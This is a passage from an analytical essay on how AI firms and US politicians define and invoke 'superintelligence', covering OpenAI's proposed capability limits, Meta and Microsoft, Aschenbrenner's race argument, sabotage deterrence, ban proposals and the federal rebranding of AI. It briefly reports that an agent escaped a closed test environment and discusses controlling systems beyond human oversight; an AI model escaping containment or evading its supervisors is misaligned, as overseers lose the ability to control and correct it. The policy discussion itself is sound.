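In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". He did not define that sense, but he promised that superintelligent tools could speed up science far beyond what people can do alone, and so greatly increase abundance. The month before, in remarks quoted by Time, he had said that AGI would matter less than people expected and that "a long continuation" would follow before superintelligence. Good and Bostrom had both thought that the step from AGI to superintelligence would probably be short.

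The post added to rumours that OpenAI had already built something extraordinary. Two weeks later, Altman told his followers on X to lower their expectations a hundredfold. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that many research problems remained unsolved, and Fortune (2025) reported his view that the company had not yet achieved superintelligence.

By June, Altman was bolder still. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, called the essay a classic example of Altman hyping the technology while playing down its arrival. That criticism has some merit, because "takeoff" usually means a rapid rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it, but Altman used it for "one smooth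 curve" on which people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also wrote that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people relied on it, though the same reasoning would have applied to a search engine twenty years earlier.

His forecasts were more definite. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and this forecast has done well, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely one such insight, although it came from a competitor. He thought robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He also described AI that helps people do AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He wanted developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country held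 too much of it. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that nobody should deploy one without being able to control it.

In April 2026, OpenAI finally defined superintelligence in a 13-page policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", as AI that can outperform "the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI" (quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI*, 2026). This definition specifies who the AI is compared with more clearly than Bostrom did in 2014. Goldman (2026), reporting on the paper for Fortune, shortened it to outperforming the smartest humans, but leaving out the AI assistance makes a large difference.

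OpenAI did not say which AI the humans may use, how large the lead over them must be, or in how many fields. If they may use last year's AI, the standard rises with every release, and a new model passes if it beats a brilliant person using an old one. If they may use the same system they are competing against, it has to do better alone than with a brilliant person's help, so the person is useless or a hindrance. Chess has probably reached that point. Mathematics had not quite reached it in November, if Alpöge's guidance made any difference to the Riemann proof. Google DeepMind's researchers considered a standard close to this second one for ASI and rejected it.

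The rest of OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) was about policy, including taxes and working hours. Goldman reported that critics considered the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI listed itself among the firms that might end up with too much of the gains. On the paper's web page, OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 for further ideas. In a separate statement of principles, Altman wrote that either a few companies or people in general would hold the power of superintelligence, and that OpenAI wanted the latter. The Decoder noted that this leaves out a third possibility, a market of many competing providers. People could all have access to superintelligence and still depend on OpenAI for it.

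### Meta and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. Meta had just paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. He had recently co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security.

On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence". He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He predicted that everyone would have a superintelligence to help them reach their own goals, make things, have adventures and be better friends, and that it would probably be built into glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasted this with the aims of unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally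 and leave humanity living on a dole.

The letter doesn't define superintelligence, but Zuckerberg told investors that day that it is AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". This is broader than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", though it doesn't specify a margin. It also fits the letter badly. A personal assistant that surpassed humans in every way would surpass Meta's engineers and could presumably run the company or design its own successor, so the letter's emphasis on friendship and adventures is strange. "Personal" describes who gets the AI and has no bearing on how capable it is. Zuckerberg acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said that Meta would be careful about what it released openly. Meta's product in this line is Muse, a personal AI agent. Such an agent can be useful with far less ability than he described to investors.

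Microsoft calls its goal "humanist superintelligence". A new agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 left Microsoft free to pursue AGI independently, and about a week later Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced his own superintelligence team. His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* uses the familiar definition that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. But the kind he wanted to build would be "problem-oriented", would "tend towards the domain specific" and would always serve people. He did not want an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy.

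His best example was medicine. Earlier that year Microsoft had tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, as a doctor would. It got 85.5% right, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20% on cases from the same set. However, the physicians worked without the colleagues, reference books and search engines they could use in a real hospital. The journal also picks hard cases from every specialty, and a general practitioner would ordinarily have referred many of them to specialists.

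Even a fair win by that margin would not make the system a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because medicine is one domain. It would be a narrow superhuman system, like AlphaFold. Whether humanist superintelligence fits the definition depends on what keeps it inside its domain. If it can't do much outside medicine, it is easier to control but is not a superintelligence. If it could do almost anything but is permitted to do only medicine, it does fit the definition, and its makers have to enforce that restriction on a machine much cleverer than they are. Suleyman's phrase "tend towards" could describe either case. He acknowledged that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that the second kind of system is safe.

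### The November 2026 proposal for limits

Some people in the industry now want to limit the ability itself. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that the idea was much discussed in October at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. On 30 November Altman and Brockman adopted a version of it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for all the leading laboratories:

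- There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These could loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.
- Before passing each capability threshold, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient.

Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it. Their reasoning goes beyond that of the Superalignment team, which in 2023 treated control as a technical problem that alignment research could solve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Such an AI might stay controllable if people wanted it to, but they would have to rely on its own assurances,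 since by assumption they could not follow what it was doing.

The limit also differs in kind from the one OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, which would have capped the speed of progress. If capability were a single number and could rise by only 20% a year, it would still be about six times higher after a decade, whether or not anyone had learned to control it. A cap set relative to human ability would hold until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. But the 2023 proposal included an inspectorate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the new one does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Faisal added that it contains no mention of governments.

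A cap on intelligence also needs a measure of it. OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. A language model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity summarises how surprised it was by the *N* tokens that came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

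Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared in position *i*. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would score 10, one that always gave it a half would score 2, and one that predicted perfectly would score 1.

This is a reasonable way to track progress within one laboratory, but it works poorly as a limit "relative to people" because people are bad at predicting text. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next token better than humans did. By that measure AI passed people years ago, and the score does not show how far ahead AI is at anything else. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure a week earlier, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains that models make by reasoning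 step by step. OpenAI's published scores are for its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects more generally that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and names Altman as someone who makes it. The objection is stronger here than against Bostrom's definition, which one can apply field by field. OpenAI may be able to avoid it in practice, because it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They can judge that for a particular model without assigning it an IQ.

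*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the proposal, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right about the current text, which restrains nobody because it gives no number and names no enforcer. But the second principle would restrain OpenAI if its rivals agreed to it and someone checked compliance. Altman and Brockman said that the company had already paused training of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

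### The charge that it is marketing

On earnings calls in the autumn of 2026, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk began to say "superintelligence" where they had said "AI". Amanda Caswell replied in her Tom's Guide column, *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, that the new name does not improve the products and that people should ask for evidence before accepting it. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) thought Altman's alarm belonged in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* because he runs one of the companies responsible for that progress.

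Caswell's charge seems right about the earnings calls. No company has a superintelligence yet, so an investor who hears the word applied to current products will be misinformed. Meta is the clearest case, because Zuckerberg used the word for both a machine that surpasses humans in every way and a helpful pair of glasses. Companies also use the adjectives "personal" and "humanist" to sell the technology, which reassures people even though its makers say they do not yet know how to control it.

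The Superalignment announcement contains the companies' best answer. If human ratings stop working at some point, there is a real stage beyond AGI at which developers need different methods. This idea is useful, and a company could test whether a model has reached that stage by planting errors in its work and seeing whether reviewers find them. It differs somewhat from Bostrom's idea because the comparison is with whoever supervises the machine. A system could surpass its supervisors in programming while remaining mediocre at biology or negotiation. The point at which human ratings stop working may be the more urgent threshold for safety, since systems could reach it well before superintelligence.

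The companies' spending is better evidence of their sincerity than their statements, but that evidence is mixed. OpenAI accepted the cost of a pause in 2026 but did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. SSI had no product to sell, so its name could hardly have been a pitch to customers, but investors gave it $3 billion before it released one.

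## Superintelligence in politics: the race, the proposed ban and the US renaming of AI

### Aschenbrenner's race

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long, which argued that the United States had to build superintelligence before China did. He expected "superintelligence, in the true sense of the word", a phrase Altman later used, by the end of the decade. He clearly meant systems far beyond the best human researchers. But his argument depends less on how these systems compare with people than on how one country's systems compare with another's, because even a system that far surpasses every living scientist gives a country no military lead if its rival has one too.

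Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold together. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student, and expected a similar jump over the next four years. The main objection is that school grades measure knowledge and short problems, while research takes months and depends on choosing the right problem. Epoch AI's test of October 2026, in which two models fell far short of a human training method, suggests that AI was still weak at this kind of work, though the forecast has until the end of 2027 to come true.

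Aschenbrenner then put numbers on Good's intelligence explosion. The owners of such an AI could run perhaps 100 million copies of it, all working on better algorithms. If efficiency normally improves by a factor of 10^0.5 (about 3.2) a year, it improves by a factor of 10⁵, or 100,000, in ten years. Aschenbrenner argued that the copies could achieve that gain in about a year.

Critics reply that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that the copies would all share the same chips. If half of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments to run, even researchers who thought infinitely fast would only double the pace. Fitting ten years of work into one would mean cutting the waiting to at most a tenth of the original time. Aschenbrenner saw this problem and answered that automated researchers might use the chips ten times as efficiently, because they would make fewer mistakes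 and learn more from small tests. That would be enough in this example, since it would cut the waiting from 50% of the original time to 5%. However, the argument depends heavily on the factor of ten, which is a guess. The easiest improvements might also run out before a decade's worth of progress was complete.

He then argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would be decisive in war. In the Gulf War of 1991, a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy much of Iraq's army while losing only a few hundred soldiers. If superintelligence sped up weapons research as much as AI research, a short lead could produce an equally large gap in military technology.

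But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country that has them can destroy its enemy's cities even if the rest of its forces are backward. Aschenbrenner suggested that a superintelligence could find hidden submarines, improve missile defences and send swarms of tiny drones to disable the other side's warheads. This may be possible, but the attacker would have to manufacture the equipment in quantity without its rival noticing, and if it missed a single submarine, it might lose several cities.

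Aschenbrenner concluded that the US government should take over the work and protect it from Chinese spies, who he thought could easily steal the laboratories' secrets. He also wanted a comfortable lead for safety, because a country two years ahead would have time to pause and fix a dangerous system, which a lead of two months would not allow. This is a good argument for having a lead, but less clearly one for racing. If China responded to an American crash programme with its own, the United States could end up with a smaller lead than it started with.

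### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) opposed such a programme. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They defined superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's 2014 definition and, like it, leaves unclear which humans are meant.

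Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang asked how a rival would see an American attempt to build superintelligence. If the United States kept control of it, it could dominate the rival. If it lost control, everyone might die. Since both outcomes threaten the rival's survival, the rival has a strong reason to stop the project early, by hacking the training run, disabling the power supply or, at worst, bombing the data centre. The United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argued that it already existed. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage any serious bid for dominance.

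The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it in return. But that doctrine discourages either side from striking first, whereas under MAIM a state would threaten to strike first, in response to research. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor is a closer precedent. The bombing destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret and on a larger scale.

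A rival also has to know there is something to sabotage. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a better training algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' files. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warned that states might miss real breakthroughs and attack over imaginary ones. Large data centres are hard to hide, but they look much the same from above whether they are training a superintelligence or running a chatbot. If Aschenbrenner is right, the intelligence explosion would take place mostly in software and could be over within a year.

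Even with perfect spying, the two sides would have to agree on what should trigger an attack. Waiting for an actual superintelligence would be too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were most worried about the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people. That is a sensible trigger, but companies are approaching it gradually. No country attacked Meta after Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that its systems had begun to improve themselves.

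Defenders of the idea can reasonably answer that deterrence has always involved some ambiguity, and that a government unsure what would provoke an attack may stay well short of it. The paper also proposed ways to make an attack less likely to start a wider war, such as building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on which responses were proportionate. These measures would help if both sides wanted stability, but they would have little effect on a government convinced that its rival was weeks from a permanent advantage.

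Wang has since become more alarmed. Late in 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Newsweek). The 1000x figure, like Urban's 170,000, has no unit. "In every field" sets a higher standard than the 2025 paper did, and one could have the same worry about a far weaker machine.

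### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

- There is broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably.
- There is strong public buy-in.

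The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is stricter than the wording in Bostrom's book, because "all humans" includes the best specialist in every field. The phrase might even mean all humans working together, which would be close to Google DeepMind's standard of tens of thousands of experts, but most readers probably take it to mean each person individually. On either reading, the ban would leave nearly all of today's AI unaffected.

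The signers came from different fields and political camps. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural networks, signed alongside Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of 2025.

The Institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The survey's sponsor was campaigning for the prohibition, but later polling also found concern about advanced AI. About two in three Americans told Politico that there was at least a moderate risk of it destroying humanity (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency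 Over AI, Demands Ban*).

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. It doesn't specify who would judge the consensus, how many scientists make it broad, or how a regulator could recognise a superintelligence before someone had built one. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures from companies that themselves talk about human extinction. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but a statute would have to make clear to companies which training runs are crimes.

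Enforcement therefore needs something inspectors can count, and the usual choice is computing power. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, and large clusters of them use a lot of electricity. Researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty in November 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than GPT-4 probably took, and would require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

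Such a cap weakens as algorithms improve. If they improve at Aschenbrenner's rate, a factor of 10^0.5 a year, then after four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that had once taken 10²⁶. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, which is much harder to police than chips. It would also outlaw many systems nowhere near superintelligence.

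Ball's more troubling objection was that a ban could concentrate power. Scientists may be unable to show that superintelligence is safe without building something close to it. A ban would then leave that work to one approved project, and whoever ran it would have no competitors. Supporters can reply that an open race may also end with one winner, as Aschenbrenner expected, and that the winner would be whoever had taken the fewest precautions. I think Ball's objection still holds against any plan that allows an approved project, but it is much weaker against a ban that allows none.

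### Sanders's bill

In the US Congress, the chief supporter of a ban is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. His draft bill of March 2026 would have halted the construction of new AI data centres, and it cited the Statement's call for a prohibition as one of its reasons (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). In September, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their ban would be permanent, whereas the Statement's would end once its two conditions were met. The Act would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

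The definition is also much broader than the Statement's. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released on 3 September, Sanders and Casar count as superintelligence any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That covers AGI too. If "human" means an average adult, the leading chatbots of 2026 arguably qualify already. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a court that read the definition this way could order companies to delete products that millions of people use.

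The Associated Press described the definition slightly differently when the two men unveiled the bill on 23 September. In its report, published by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a system has to exceed human cognitive ability. Without "match", a machine that only equalled people would be exempt, but because neither version includes Bostrom's "greatly", narrowly outperforming an unspecified human would still be enough.

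The bill's second test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what the bill's supporters fear, and it doesn't require deciding which humans to compare the machine with. Oddly, Sanders and Casar also count "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as disempowerment, though a fairly ordinary hacking program might undermine a government without threatening humanity.

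People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. He told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

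On 2 December 2026 Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. He cited Hinton and Bengio on the risk of extinction. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) listed Musk, Wang and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the others whose warnings he planned to quote. Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

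The declaration had no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has sat in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers and could hold hearings and votes on it. It would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and Trump has resisted even milder regulation.

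### "Super Intelligence" in the US government

Trump prefers to use "superintelligence" for AI that already exists. On 22 September 2026, the day of his speech to the United Nations, he announced that AI would be called "super intelligence" in official documents (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between that and "superior intelligence". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 29 September, after a White House summit with technology executives, he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

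The order borrows its definition from an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). That law covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. An email spam filter meets every part of this:

- It is a machine-based system, and its users have given it an objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox.
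- It predicts how likely each message is to be spam.
- It decides which folder the message goes into, and so influences a virtual environment.

The spam filter is therefore a Super Intelligence in the federal government's vocabulary, and even a bad one would qualify, because the statute doesn't set a level of performance. The filter falls far short of Bostrom's definition. It works in a single domain, and its advantage there is speed and consistency, since an attentive person can usually recognise junk mail at least as well.

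The order's definition of Super Intelligence may also exclude the machine that worries people most. A superintelligence that had replaced its makers' goals with its own would arguably no longer be working towards "human-defined objectives". Lawyers would probably find a way to include such a machine, but its inclusion is not certain, as the spam filter's is.

The White House gave several reasons for the change. Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to a fact sheet, the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking, and the order says that today's frontier systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the name was new. The complaint about copying has some basis. When John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, they hoped to make machines "simulate" every feature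 of intelligence. But the proposal also listed machines that improve themselves among its topics, which weakens the order's claim about what was envisioned. The order also applies the new name to all AI systems, not only frontier ones.

The legal effects are small for now. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explained that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, and that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers. But it saw a risk that federal terms would diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

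The order could also lead to a larger change, because it gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the definition of AI. Eight days after that deadline, Giella was still explaining the term by citing the order's reference to the old statute. Congress would have to pass an act to make any new definition law.

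The day after Trump signed the order, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". A company that sells the same fraud detector to both governments may now find it called SI in federal documents and AI in California's.

Federal agencies haven't been consistent either. On 8 October Trump called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY" while his own White House was still using the phrase, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), relaying an Axios report. Giella found that most officials had complied by December but that both terms were still in use. On its web page about Pax Silica, an AI supply chain agreement, the State Department describes it as a flagship effort on Super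 Intelligence, but the page then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate. On 4 December, however, Trump called the name "a much more accurate term", though he added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

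The renaming also makes the argument about a ban harder to follow. Someone who learned the word from a federal website could reasonably think that Sanders wants to ban ordinary AI software such as spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised on 1 December that the next Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models that are "close to" superintelligence or already there, which would still apply the word to models that fall short of it.
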